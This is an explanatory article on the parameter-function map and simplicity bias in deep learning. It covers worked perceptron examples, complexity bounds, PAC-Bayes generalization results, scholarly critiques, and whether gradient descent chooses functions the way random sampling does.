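# The parameter-function map and simplicity bias in deep learning

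## What is the parameter-function map, and in what sense is it biased toward simple functions?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. It passes an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, through layers of simple units that multiply, add and apply a nonlinear step, and produces an output, such as the label "cat". To train a network, programmers start from random parameters and adjust them until the outputs match the known answers for a set of examples, called the training data. The usual method is stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly moves the parameters in the direction that lowers the error on a small batch of examples. A network generalizes when it also gives correct answers for inputs outside the training data.

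Classical learning theory gives little reason to expect deep networks to generalize. They typically have far more parameters than training examples, so they should overfit, matching accidental details of those examples and failing on new ones. In 2017, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, after giving the photographs random labels. The networks memorized the random labels in not much more time than training on the true labels took. Zhang and colleagues also found that networks generalize without the usual safeguards against overfitting, such as penalties on large weights. So a network that does well on real photographs could also have represented a great many other functions that fit the same training data but fail on new pictures. A learning method's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one function over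 others that fit the data equally well, and the puzzle is where the inductive bias of deep networks comes from.

Many researchers looked to SGD to explain why deep networks generalize. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep Learning Generalizes Because the Parameter-Function Map Is Biased Towards Simple Functions*, attributed it to a bias in the network itself, present before any training. Their paper, which appeared at a conference in 2019, started a line of work that has since spread into arguments about what goals an advanced AI system would acquire. This work has tended to merge three claims: that networks with random parameters mostly compute simple functions, that trained networks inherit this tendency, and that the tendency is evidence about a trained model's goals. Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the next. The first is the easiest to test because it requires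 no training.

### From parameters to functions

A network's parameter-function map takes each complete setting of its parameters, θ, to the function f that the network computes with those parameters. Here, a function means the full table of which output goes with which input. The map is many-to-one. For example, swapping two units in a layer, along with all their connections, changes the parameters but not the function. Some functions may therefore occupy much more of the parameter space than others. The prior over functions, P(f), measures this as the probability that a network with randomly drawn parameters computes f. This probability depends on the distribution the parameters are drawn from, usually a Gaussian or a uniform one.

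A single unit with two inputs, x1 and x2, each 0 or 1, is small enough to work through by hand. It outputs 1 when w1x1 + w2x2 is above 0, and otherwise 0. We draw the weights w1 and w2 independently from the same Gaussian centered on 0. On the input (0,0) the sum is 0 whatever the weights are, so the unit outputs 0. That leaves three inputs, and therefore eight conceivable functions.

| Outputs on (0,1), (1,0), (1,1) | Function | Weights that produce it | P(f) |
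|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | always 0 | both negative | 1/4 |
| 1, 1, 1 | OR | both positive | 1/4 |
| 0, 1, 1 | copy x1 | w1 positive, w2 negative, w1 larger in size | 1/8 |
| 0, 1, 0 | x1 and not x2 | w1 positive, w2 negative, w2 larger in size | 1/8 |
| 1, 0, 1 | copy x2 | w2 positive, w1 negative, w2 larger in size | 1/8 |
| 1, 0, 0 | x2 and not x1 | w2 positive, w1 negative, w1 larger in size | 1/8 |
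| 0, 0, 1 | AND | none | 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | XOR (exactly one input is 1) | none | 0 |

The quarters arise because each weight is independently positive or negative with equal probability. When the signs differ, either weight is equally likely to be larger in absolute value, which splits a quarter into two eighths. No choice of weights gives AND, which would need two weights that are each at most 0 but add up to more than 0, or XOR, which would need two positive weights that add up to at most 0.

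The map is plainly uneven, but at this size it is harder to say whether it favors simple functions. "Always 0" is as simple as a function gets, but few people would call OR simpler than copying x1. The two zeros reflect a limit on what the network can express, rather than a bias among the functions it can express, because a single unit of this kind cannot compute those two functions under any weights.

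The pattern in the table is an instance of a theorem from *Neural Networks Are a priori Biased Towards Boolean Functions with Low Entropy* (Mingard, Skalse and colleagues, 2019). The theorem covers this unit, a perceptron without a threshold term, with any number n of input variables. If t is the number of the 2^n possible inputs on which the unit outputs 1, then every value of t from 0 to 2^n − 1 has probability 2^−n. In the table n is 2, and the probabilities for each of t = 0, 1, 2 and 3 add up to 1/4. The proof draws the weights in two steps, first their sizes and then their signs. For almost any fixed sizes, each of the 2^n patterns of signs gives a different t. In the small example, if w1 is the larger weight in size, then plus-plus gives 3, plus-minus gives 2, minus-plus gives 1 and minus-minus gives 0. So as long as all sign patterns are equally likely, all values of t are too, whatever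 the exact shape of the weight distribution.

The bias arises because some values of t are shared by many more functions than others. With five inputs, "always 0" is the only function with t = 0, so it gets the full 1/32. Five functions share the 1/32 for t = 1, and the 370 functions the perceptron can compute with t = 16 share another 1/32. A function that gives the same answer for nearly every input is therefore far more probable than a balanced one. Mingard and colleagues call this a bias toward low entropy, where entropy measures how evenly a function's outputs divide between 0 and 1.

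Entropy is a crude measure of complexity, because a function that copies one input is trivial to describe but has the highest possible entropy. Entropy also cannot explain a further bias within the group of 370. With Gaussian weights, the function that copies the last input appears about ten times as often as the group's average, and with uniform weights about three times as often. Mingard and colleagues also proved that in very wide ReLU networks (described below), extra layers never weaken the average bias toward low entropy and usually strengthen it. They found one exception to the bias, which occurs when the inputs are −1 and 1 instead of 0 and 1. The threshold-free perceptron then always outputs 1 on exactly half of the inputs, so it has no entropy bias unless one adds layers or a threshold.

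### Measuring simplicity, and a bound on P(f)

Comparing the simplicity of functions in general requires a measure that does not depend on a particular kind of network. The standard theoretical choice is Kolmogorov complexity, K(f), the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of f. For a function of Boolean (0 or 1) inputs, the description can be the output column of its truth table, written as a string of bits. A very short program can output a million zeros, but a string recording a million coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than itself. The choice of programming language changes K by at most a constant, which is negligible for long enough strings.

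No general procedure can compute K, so experiments use substitutes. The main one is Lempel-Ziv complexity, which comes from a compression algorithm that reads a string and cuts it into "words", starting a new word whenever the continuation no longer copies something earlier. The version in these papers averages the word counts from reading the string forward and backward, then multiplies by the base-2 logarithm of the string's length, with a special low value for constant strings. For 128 bits, a constant string scores 7, the alternating string 0101… scores 21, and a typical random string scores well over 100. The measure can give a high score to a string with low K, such as the digits of π, which a short program can generate but which no compression algorithm of this type would identify as simple.

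The link between complexity and probability comes from Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, a paper about maps in general, with examples from RNA folding to a model of financial trading. In their argument, someone who has the map and knows the size of its input space can run the map on every input, count how often each output appears, and give each output a codeword, with shorter codewords for more common outputs. Standard coding theory allows a codeword of about 1 − log2 P(x) bits for an output x of probability P(x), so an output that appears once in 1,024 draws gets about 11 bits. The codeword and the instructions for decoding it together form a program that prints x, so a frequent output always has a short description, given the map.

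If the map itself also has a short description, the phrase "given the map" costs little and can be dropped. With a computable substitute in place of K, and two constants a and b that depend on the map and not on the output, the result for neural networks reads

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b).

The upper bound on a function's probability falls exponentially as its complexity rises. This is called simplicity bias. Dingle and colleagues list five conditions for it: the map must be simple, have many more inputs than outputs, have many outputs, be nonlinear, and not produce strings that look random but aren't, like the digits of π. Valle Pérez and colleagues argue that neural networks meet these conditions. The map counts as simple because its procedure (read the parameters, fill in the network, evaluate it on every input) is short to describe, while a typical Boolean function of n inputs takes about 2^n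 bits to write down.

This inequality implies that if a map of this sort is biased, the functions with high probability must be simple, but it does not show that any map is biased. A map that made all N functions equally likely would also satisfy it, because each function would have probability 1/N and, by Dingle and colleagues' own estimate of a, the upper bound falls only to about 1/N even for the most complex functions. Mingard and colleagues make the same point, and their perceptron theorem matters because it proves a bias without presupposing one. They also report that Greg Yang and Hadi Salman found settings under which P(f) looks close to uniform, and they attribute this to extreme weight scales combined with activation functions such as tanh.

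A map can be strongly biased without favoring simple outputs. Dingle and colleagues built a map from a fixed 32-by-32 matrix of random plus and minus ones, followed by a threshold step much like the one in the perceptron. More than half of the inputs mapped to fewer than 0.1% of the outputs, but an output's probability was unrelated to its complexity. A random matrix takes many bits to specify, so the map was not simple, and its outputs reflected the matrix's particular random entries. *Exploring Simplicity Bias in 1D Dynamical Systems*, a later paper in the same tradition, still treats the question of which systems will show simplicity bias as open.

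The bound gives only an upper limit on a function's probability, so a simple function may still be rare. It also applies to individual functions, not to classes of functions. Complex functions vastly outnumber simple ones, so together they can have most of the probability even when a given simple function is far more likely than a given complex one.

### Counting functions in random networks

Whether real networks are biased must therefore be tested by experiment. Valle Pérez and colleagues used a small network with seven Boolean inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units each (a ReLU unit passes on its input if that is positive and otherwise outputs 0), and one Boolean output. Seven Boolean inputs make 128 possible input strings, so there are 2^128 possible functions, about 3.4 × 10^38, and the network can express almost all of them. They drew parameters at random, up to 10^10 times, and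 counted how often each function appeared.

Some functions came up many times in ten billion draws, although the chance of even one repeat would be below one in a billion billion if all functions were equally likely. The functions' frequencies followed Zipf's law, in which the r-th most common item has a frequency proportional to 1/r. The researchers used the formula P(r) = 1/(r ln N) with N = 2^128, which has no adjustable constants and gives the most common function a probability of about 1%. Changing the distribution of the parameters barely changed the curve of frequency against rank.

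The often-repeated figure that P(f) ranges over 39 orders of magnitude is an extrapolation from this fit, not a measurement. Ten billion draws cannot reveal a probability smaller than about one in ten billion, so the data cover at most ten of those orders of magnitude, and the rest assume that the same law holds down to the last function. Evidence from smaller systems is mixed. For a seven-input perceptron with a threshold, Mingard and colleagues extrapolated a similar power law and predicted 7.63 × 10^9 expressible functions, 91% of the true number. For a five-input perceptron, where they could sample every function, the probabilities departed from the law at the far end of the ranking. The bias is enormous even if the law fails there.

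In a sample of 10^8 parameter draws, every function with high probability had low Lempel-Ziv complexity. The same pattern held for other complexity measures, including the size of the smallest Boolean formula for the function. Going from no hidden layers to two introduced complex functions that the network could not express before, but increasing the depth to five and then eight layers shifted the distribution back toward simple functions.

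In networks of practical size, the probability of a function can't be estimated by counting how often random parameters produce it, because no function would ever come up twice. Valle Pérez and colleagues instead took 1,000 random images from CIFAR10 and a four-layer convolutional network, a type then standard for images. They drew 250 sets of random parameters and recorded how each network sorted the images into two classes. They measured the complexity of each labeling by the share of images that have a near neighbor in the other class, and calculated its probability from a Gaussian process, an idealization that becomes exact as networks grow infinitely wide. Probability correlated strongly with simplicity. This suggests that the effect isn't limited to toy networks, but it is weaker evidence than the Boolean experiment because the probabilities were calculated rather than observed, and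 the direct check of the idealization against counted frequencies used a different network and only ten images.

### How much depends on the architecture

All of these multilayer experiments used ReLU units, and this choice matters a good deal. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) drew random weights for many network designs and evaluated each network on a regular grid of points. The grid was usually two-dimensional, so the function could be viewed as a grayscale picture. They then measured how quickly the picture varied and how compressible it was. Random ReLU networks produced smooth, simple pictures almost every time, at any depth and any size of weights. Networks with tanh, Gaussian or sine activations had no such fixed preference, and the complexity of their functions rose sharply with depth and with larger weights.

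Other components can raise or lower complexity. Residual connections, which let a signal skip past a layer, reduced complexity to some of the lowest levels for every activation. Layer normalization, which rescales a layer's values to a standard range, removed the effect of weight size. Gating, in which parts of the network multiply one another, raised complexity even with ReLU. Width had no effect. The team also built a counterexample to any general law, a network whose parameters are the strengths of sine waves of all frequencies. With random weights, it computes something like white noise, and it is practically useless even though gradient descent can train it. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) also mentions a 2025 design whose special activations induce a bias toward complex functions.

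Simplicity bias is therefore a property of particular designs. Teney and colleagues suggest that ReLUs and residual connections became popular partly because they produce this bias, which would mean that today's networks have it through researchers' trial and error. Most of their models were tiny, but they ran one test on GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. They gave it fresh random weights 1,000 times and had it generate 100 tokens (word fragments) each time. The sequences were fairly compressible, more so with ReLU and less so with tanh or sine. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) reports a related effect in small untrained models of the GPT-2 and LLaMA-2 types. When given 2,000 sequences of random tokens, these models had an abnormally strong tendency to predict the same next token for all of them, from a vocabulary of about 50,000. The tendency grew with model size and input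 length.

GPT-2 and LLaMA-2 are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. The most exact results for transformers concern sensitivity. The sensitivity of a Boolean function at a given input is the number of single bits whose flipping changes the output. In *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022) compared transformers with random weights to LSTMs with random weights. LSTMs are an older design that reads its input one step at a time. For a typical Boolean function, flipping a random bit changes the output half the time. When the weights were drawn from a wide range, LSTMs were less sensitive than this, and transformers were heavily concentrated near zero sensitivity. With the initialization that practitioners use, both had low sensitivity and the gap between them was small.

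Bhattamishra and colleagues note that low sensitivity implies low Kolmogorov complexity, but a function with low Kolmogorov complexity can still have high sensitivity. For example, parity, which is whether a string contains an even number of ones, can be computed in one line of code but has the highest possible sensitivity, because flipping any bit changes the answer.

Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) proved a theorem about this gap in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*. They fixed the size of a transformer, drew its parameters at random and let the input length N grow. With probability 1, once N is large enough, a transformer of width D with L layers has at least N^((D−1)/2L − 5) input strings for which flipping any single bit leaves the output unchanged. A uniformly random Boolean function has at least one such string only about 63%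 of the time, so the prevalence of insensitive functions alone does not explain the result.

Parity has no such strings, and neither does the function that copies the first bit, so both occupy exactly zero share of the parameter space. The theorem applies in the limit of long inputs and requires the network to answer with a fixed margin of confidence; at moderate lengths, transformers easily learn to copy the first bit. Copying one bit is about as simple as a function can be by Kolmogorov's measure, but the Dingle bound allows it to have zero volume in the limit because it is only an upper bound. A short description in an ordinary programming language therefore doesn't guarantee a large P(f), and what counts as simple for a transformer depends partly on the transformer itself.

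## Does a bias toward simple functions explain why networks generalize?

The bias described so far belongs to networks that nobody has trained. To connect it to generalization, Valle Pérez and colleagues treat training as an application of Bayes' rule, which updates the probability of a function f in the light of a training set S:

P(f | S) = P(S | f) × P(f) / P(S).

For a learner that accepts only a perfect fit, P(S | f) is 1 if f fits every example in the training set S and 0 if it doesn't. P(S) is the marginal likelihood, the probability that randomly drawn parameters fit all of S, and it equals the sum of P(f) over the functions that fit. Conditioning on the training data therefore eliminates the functions that don't fit and leaves the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged.

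In the two-input example above, suppose the only training example is the input (1,1) with the label 1. Three functions with nonzero probability fit it: OR, with a prior probability of 1/4, and the two copying functions, with 1/8 each. P(S) is 1/2, so the updated probabilities are 1/2 for OR and 1/4 for each copying function. OR is still twice as likely as either of the others.

A Boolean function with seven inputs assigns an output to each of 128 possible input strings. If the training set contains 64 of these strings, 2^64 functions (about 2 × 10^19) fit it perfectly, and exactly half of them output 1 on any given unseen input. A learner that picks uniformly among these functions therefore does no better than guessing on unseen inputs. A learner whose prior strongly favors simple functions will usually pick a simple one, which helps if the target function is also simple. Valle Pérez and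 colleagues expect targets in real problems to be simple because real data are highly structured. Their argument also assumes that gradient descent picks functions roughly in proportion to P(f | S), which is a separate empirical question.

### A bound on the error

The argument has a quantitative version, which comes from PAC-Bayes theory, a branch of learning theory that gives guarantees for learners with a prior (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"). Suppose a learner draws a function from P(f | S) after seeing m training examples. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of those examples, its expected error ε on new examples from the same source satisfies

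−ln(1 − ε) ≤ [ln(1/P(S)) + ln(2m/δ)] / (m − 1).

The proof starts from the fact that a function with error ε labels m independent examples correctly with probability (1 − ε)^m. On average, all the functions with an error of ε or more therefore contribute at most (1 − ε)^m to P(S). If P(S) is much larger than that, nearly all of it must come from functions with a lower error. The term ln(2m/δ) is there because the bound must hold with near certainty, and it matters little when m is large. The number of parameters does not appear in the bound, so the guarantee can be useful even for a huge network.

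Valle Pérez and colleagues calculated the bound for 10,000 images from each of three collections, MNIST (handwritten digits), fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR10. They merged the ten classes of each collection into two, so guessing gives an error of about 0.5. The last column below lists the P(S) implied by each bound, found by solving the inequality for P(S) with δ set to 0.05.

| Images | Network | Actual error | Bound | Implied P(S) |
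|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | convolutional | 0.023 | 0.134 | 10^−619 |
| MNIST | fully connected | 0.031 | 0.169 | 10^−798 |
| fashion-MNIST | convolutional | 0.071 | 0.175 | 10^−830 |
| fashion-MNIST | fully connected | 0.070 | 0.188 | 10^−899 |
| CIFAR10 | convolutional | 0.320 | 0.485 | 10^−2876 |
| CIFAR10 | fully connected | 0.341 | 0.518 | 10^−3164 |

If all labelings of 10,000 images were equally likely, each would have a probability of 2^−10,000, or about 10^−3010. A random convolutional network labels the MNIST images correctly with a probability of only about 10^−619, but that is still some 10^2391 times the uniform probability. This higher probability lowers the bound from 0.5 to 0.134.

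The theorem guarantees almost nothing on CIFAR10. The convolutional network's bound is barely below 0.5, and the fully connected network's bound is worse than guessing, although that network labeled about two thirds of new images correctly after training. Its implied P(S) is even lower than 10^−3010, the value if all labelings were equally likely. This may be an artifact, because the researchers could only approximate P(S). On sets of 1,000 images, two approximation methods gave values of ln P(S) that differed by up to about 10%, and a 5% error in ln P(S) would be enough to move the network's value above 10^−3010.

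The trend across datasets is better evidence than the individual values. The bounds rank the three datasets in the same order of difficulty as the actual errors do. When Valle Pérez and colleagues randomized a growing share of the labels, the bound and the actual error rose together, while P(S) fell by many orders of magnitude. Because P(S) depends on the labels, the bound differs between true and random labels, which bears directly on the puzzle that Zhang and colleagues raised. A bound based only on what a network can express has to be the same for both.

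### Why each simple function must be so much likelier

A bias toward simple functions helps only if it is strong enough to offset the much larger number of complex functions. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) calculates how strong it has to be. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If all functions were equally likely, about half of the total probability would be at the maximum complexity, a quarter one bit below it, and so on. If a network's probability of producing a given function, P(f), falls as 2^−K, the two exponentials cancel. There are about a million times as many functions at 20 bits as at 0 bits, but each is about a million times less likely, so the total probability at each complexity, P(K), is the same.

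Across 10^8 sets of random weights for a seven-input network, P(K) was indeed nearly flat. A random draw is therefore about as likely to land at a high complexity as at a low one, although an individual simple function is far likelier than an individual complex one. It is misleading to say that random networks "mostly" compute simple functions.

A flat P(K) is still very different from no bias. If all functions were equally likely and we had an ideal measure of complexity, the chance of drawing a function at least 20 bits below the maximum complexity would be about one in a million. If P(K) were exactly flat between 0 and 128 bits, the chance would be more than four in five.

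The cancellation is also easily upset. If P(f) fell as 2^−0.9K, the total probability of functions of complexity K would grow as 2^0.1K, and functions of 100 bits would together be about a thousand times as likely as functions of 0 bits. Mingard and colleagues argue that such a learner would probably overfit. If P(f) fell much faster than 2^−K, the learner would struggle to find complex functions even when they were needed to fit the data.

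### Weakening the bias on purpose

In earlier studies, researchers could not change the bias much, so some other property of the networks might have been responsible for their good performance. Mingard and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their own previous work. Networks with tanh units offered a way around it because their bias, unlike that of ReLU networks, depends on the size of the weights. As the spread of the initial weights increases, a tanh network's bias weakens and the network enters what physicists call a chaotic regime, in which small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer.

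The team used tanh networks with seven Boolean inputs and ten layers, and varied the standard deviation of the initial weights from 1 to 8. At 1, the prior resembled that of a ReLU network. At 8, the team estimated that the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as likely as the average function, but complex functions were so numerous that nearly all random draws were complex.

They then trained the networks with a variant of SGD on 64 of the 128 inputs, from 1,000 random starting points, and tested them on the other 64. On simple targets, the networks with the weaker bias made many more errors. They typically learned functions more complex than the target, while the strongly biased networks most often learned a function simpler than the target. Both did badly on very complex targets, as theory requires, because no learner can do better than another on average over all possible targets.

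In a further test, Mingard and colleagues discarded every learned function above a chosen complexity limit. As they raised the limit past the target's complexity, the error rose steadily for a learner with no bias but hardly changed for the strongly biased network. The network's prior had the effect that classical theory attributes to a hard limit on what a model can express.

The team also tried to predict the outcome of training without modeling the training algorithm. For each complexity, they multiplied P(K) by the chance that a function of that complexity would fit m random examples. They estimated this chance from the five functions with the lowest error. The product captured the main trends in what SGD found for three targets, several training set sizes, and both the strong and weak bias.

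The same manipulation worked on images. The researchers trained fully connected tanh networks on 1,000 MNIST images and 5,000 CIFAR10 images until they fit every training label. Wider initial weights and more layers both raised the error on new images. On MNIST, wider weights also made random networks compute more complex functions, and the more strongly biased network's advantage shrank when the researchers corrupted a quarter or half of the labels.

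The image results are weaker evidence than the Boolean ones. The distribution of initial weights determines the prior, but gradient descent also starts from those weights, so widening the distribution could harm generalization other than by changing the prior. In the Boolean system, the successful prediction is evidence against this explanation because it used only the prior and the data. The image networks were too large for the same calculation.

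Mingard and colleagues distinguish two questions about generalization. The first-order question is why a model that could fit almost anything generalizes at all. The second-order question is how to improve a model that already generalizes reasonably well, for example by changing its architecture or tuning its training. They claim to answer only the first. In the table above, both networks beat guessing on CIFAR10 by at least 15 percentage points but differ from each other by only two. Second-order effects are not always small, however. Mingard and colleagues think that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 probably comes from biases that the optimizer adds, including its ability to learn useful features. If so, their explanation helps account for why large language models and small image classifiers both generalize, but not for much of what makes the language models better.

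### Is simplicity doing the explaining?

*Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) objects to explanations of this kind, including the work of Mingard and colleagues. Occam's razor is the maxim that one should prefer simpler hypotheses. Classical learning theory supports a version of it in which simplicity is a property of a class of functions. A class is simple if it is too inflexible to fit arbitrary labels, and a theorem guarantees that a function chosen from such a class will do about as well on new data as on the training data. This guarantee doesn't depend on whether the individual functions are simple. It holds for a small class made up entirely of complicated functions, but not for the family of curves sin(αx), which is too flexible even though it has a single parameter.

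The newer explanations attribute simplicity to single functions. Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that this kind of simplicity depends on the encoding, since changing the language can make a short description long or a long one short. For any two languages, description lengths differ by at most a constant, but Sterkenburg (2026) points out in *Solomonoff Induction* that for any given string one can choose the languages to make the difference as large as one likes. This matters for the Boolean experiments because each function is a string of only 128 bits, and a language could have a short built-in command for any of them.

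Sterkenburg and colleagues also know of no theorem that connects the simplicity of individual functions to generalization the way the classical theorem does for classes of functions. They conclude that the word "simplicity" makes a substantive assumption about the data look like a familiar rule of method.

The best reply is that the PAC-Bayes bound contains no measure of simplicity. It holds for any prior fixed before seeing the data, even one that favors very complicated functions, and its limit on the error is low whenever that prior makes P(S) large. The prior comes from the network itself, so nobody has to choose a language for measuring simplicity. Lempel-Ziv complexity only helps describe which functions the prior favors.

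*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) adds that such a prior has the same role as a small class of functions in classical theory. P(S) is at least the prior probability of the target, since the target fits the data. If that probability is one in a million, then 1,000 training examples guarantee an error of at most about 2.4%, with 95% confidence. This guarantee is about as good as the one for a learner that chooses from only a million functions, however many the network can express.

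Sterkenburg and colleagues anticipate a reply of this kind. They answer that PAC-Bayes bounds are tight only when the functions that fit the data are probable under the prior, so the argument still relies on an assumption about the data. They are right that the bound doesn't explain why the prior suits the data. But researchers don't have to assume that it does, because the inequality holds for every source of data and they can estimate P(S) from the training labels. The classical theory has a similar gap, as Sterkenburg and colleagues say. A simple class guarantees that training error is a good guide to true error, but whether any function in the class is accurate depends on the problem.

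The theorem does not explain why P(S) for MNIST is about 10^−619 instead of 10^−3010. *Deep lifts* (2026) notes a related limit of PAC-Bayes bounds whose priors favor compressible models. These bounds are strong even for modern networks, but they certify numerical values for particular cases and give no formula for how the error falls as data accumulate.

Sterkenburg and colleagues consider several explanations for the match between prior and data. One is that the world is simple, but they find this assumption too strong to explain much. People might also create some of the simplicity when they collect, sort and label data. A more modest approach looks for the relevant structure one field at a time. Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss Batterman and Woodward's argument that natural images have characteristic statistical patterns that deep networks are well suited to exploit. They also cite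 evidence that the match isn't universal. Teney and colleagues later found that ReLU networks are close to optimal for classifying images but poorly suited to other tasks, such as learning from tables of data.

### Weight size and compression

*Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (Musat, 2026) makes the choice of encoding look less arbitrary. Musat studied looped transformers with fixed-precision weights, which apply the same block of layers repeatedly and can therefore run any program. He proved that the smallest total weight size such a network needs to compute f, suitably scaled, approaches K(f)/log2 K(f) as K(f) grows. The logarithm appears because a network can store information in the positions of its nonzero weights, and each position encodes about log2 K(f) bits. To leading order, a program of a million bits needs about 50,000 nonzero weights.

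Practitioners routinely use weight decay, a penalty that shrinks weights during training. Musat's theorem implies that the best possible solution under a well-chosen penalty is close to the best compression of the data. He also uses the weights of any single network that fits the data to bound that network's error. Like the PAC-Bayes bound, this bound holds for all data but is useful only in some cases, here when a network with small weights fits the data.

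The theorem concerns the smallest weights, not the random weights behind the parameter-function map. Musat looked for a similar link for random weights and got a partly negative result. Suppose one draws the weights of ever larger looped networks independently from a common distribution. If the expected number of nonzero weights grows without limit, networks with small total weight almost never occur. If that number stays finite, almost every network produces no output. Musat leaves open whether the first case could still favor short programs in some other way. So nobody has yet shown that P(f) for networks that can run any program has the simplicity bias found in ordinary networks.

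All of these bounds concern new examples from the same source as the training data. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) shows that a preference for simple functions can do harm when the source changes. The paper treats a trained network as a compressor that minimizes the total number of bits needed to describe a model and correct its predictions. The description has a fixed length, while the corrections take more bits as the number of examples grows. If one model takes 100 bits to describe and half a bit per example to correct, and another takes 1,000 bits to describe and a tenth of a bit per example to correct, the first needs fewer bits in total below 2,250 examples and the second needs fewer above that.

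Marty and colleagues tested this by training networks to judge whether handwritten digits were below or above 5. In one version, the digit's color was an easy but unreliable clue. With few examples, networks relied on color and failed when the researchers broke the link between color and label. With more examples, they switched to the digit's shape. In another version, each image carried a small watermark that predicted the label better than shape did but required memorizing many patterns. Networks relied on shape at intermediate amounts of data but switched to the watermark with more, so the additional data made them less reliable when the watermark no longer predicted the label.

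The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. The team measured a feature's complexity by how much data a network needed to learn it, so "simple" here means easy for that kind of network to learn. They measured each feature separately and then predicted which one a network would use when several were present, so the prediction is not circular.

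## Does gradient descent choose functions as random sampling would?

The Bayesian argument describes guess-and-check, which draws random parameters until they fit the training data S. This procedure finds each function f with probability P(f | S). Real training starts from a single random draw and follows the gradient. The bias of random networks therefore carries over to trained ones only if SGD finds each function about as often as guess-and-check does.

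On the rival view, SGD has a useful bias of its own. Keskar and colleagues reported in 2016 that networks trained with small batches generalize up to 5% better than identical networks trained with large ones. In 2018, Soudry and colleagues proved that when a straight line can separate two classes, gradient descent on a linear classifier moves toward the line with the widest margin, the one farthest from the nearest examples.

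Gradient descent and random sampling can choose functions with different probabilities even in the two-input unit from the earlier example, trained only on the input (1,1) with label 1. The error depends only on the sum w1 + w2, so gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount. Half of random starts already fit the example. For the other half, small steps raise both weights until the sum just passes 0. At that point one weight is positive and the other negative, so the unit copies one of its inputs. Cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, keeps falling as the sum grows, so further training eventually makes both weights positive and the unit computes OR.

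| Procedure | OR | Copy x1 | Copy x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess-and-check | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Gradient descent, stopped at the first fit | 1/4 | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| Gradient descent, continued indefinitely | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Guess-and-check favors OR by only a factor of two here, a preference that SGD could easily reverse. In real networks the probabilities differ by many orders of magnitude, which is the main reason to expect SGD to agree better with guess-and-check there. SGD's chance of finding f depends on the function's basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which training leads to f. If one function occupies 10^20 times as much parameter space as another, its basin of attraction is probably larger too.

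### Counting what SGD finds

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues tested this expectation on individual functions in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020). It is impossible to list a network's outputs for every possible image, so they identified each function by the labels it gives to a small test set, usually 100 images. Two networks count as the same function if they label those images identically, even if their weights are very different and they would disagree on other images.

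In the main experiment, the team trained a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units to tell even digits from odd ones, using 10,000 MNIST images. They trained it a million times from fresh random weights, stopped each run after the first pass with no training errors, and counted how often each labeling of the test set came up. Drawing random weights until the network fit all 10,000 images would take far too long, so they approximated P(f | S) with a Gaussian process, the infinite-width idealization that Valle Pérez and colleagues had used, and drew a million labelings from it.

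There are about 10^30 ways to label 100 images, but the same few tens of labelings accounted for 90% of the probability under both SGD and Gaussian process sampling. The probabilities that the two methods gave to each of these labelings typically differed by less than a factor of ten. Labelings that appeared in both samples covered 97.7% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the Gaussian process draws. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Gaussian process.

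The correlation also held for convolutional networks on Fashion-MNIST, an LSTM that classified film reviews, and networks trained on a small set of radar measurements of the ionosphere. It held for Adam and three other common variants of SGD, and it grew tighter as the number of training images rose from 1,000 to 20,000. The match was looser with cross-entropy loss, possibly because the Gaussian process then needs a further approximation.

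This is strong evidence for small image classifiers, though the figure of 10^30 makes it look stronger than it is. Both procedures label about 98 of the 100 images correctly. Mingard and colleagues also found that errors on different images are nearly independent, so multiplying the error rates for single images gives a good estimate of a whole labeling's probability. Much of the agreement therefore arises because the same images are about equally hard for both procedures. A factor of ten is also small on a scale of 30 orders of magnitude, but it would allow SGD to find, in 20% of runs, a function that random sampling finds in 2%.

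The measured deviations from random sampling are of this ordinary size. With Adam and cross-entropy loss, raising the batch size from 32 to 512 raised the test error from 1.13% to 2.67%, although P(f | S) doesn't depend on batch size. Quadrupling the learning rate then lowered the error to 2.14%.

The deviation was much larger when the team randomized 20% of the training labels. The trained networks then had an average error of 13.4%, against 5.8% for the Gaussian process. The labelings that both procedures found covered 99.3% of the Gaussian process's probability but only 24.3% of the optimizer's. Training therefore found nearly all the labelings that random sampling favored, but also many that random sampling almost never produces. Mingard and colleagues attribute this to a weaker bias in P(f | S) when the labels are partly random, which lets other influences on training matter more. If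 they are right, the correspondence depends on the problem having a strongly preferred answer and is not a general property of SGD.

### Guess-and-check with real networks

Running guess-and-check on finite networks is a more direct test than the Gaussian process. In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) did this and also trained networks with other gradient-free methods. These networks generalized too, and they concluded that generalization does not depend strongly on the optimizer. They proposed the volume hypothesis, which holds that parameter settings that generalize well fill most of the parameter space that fits the data, so almost any search will find one.

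Guess-and-check experiments use tiny training sets because larger ones would require too many draws. If a random network labeled images in two classes by coin flips, it would fit 32 of them about once in four billion draws.

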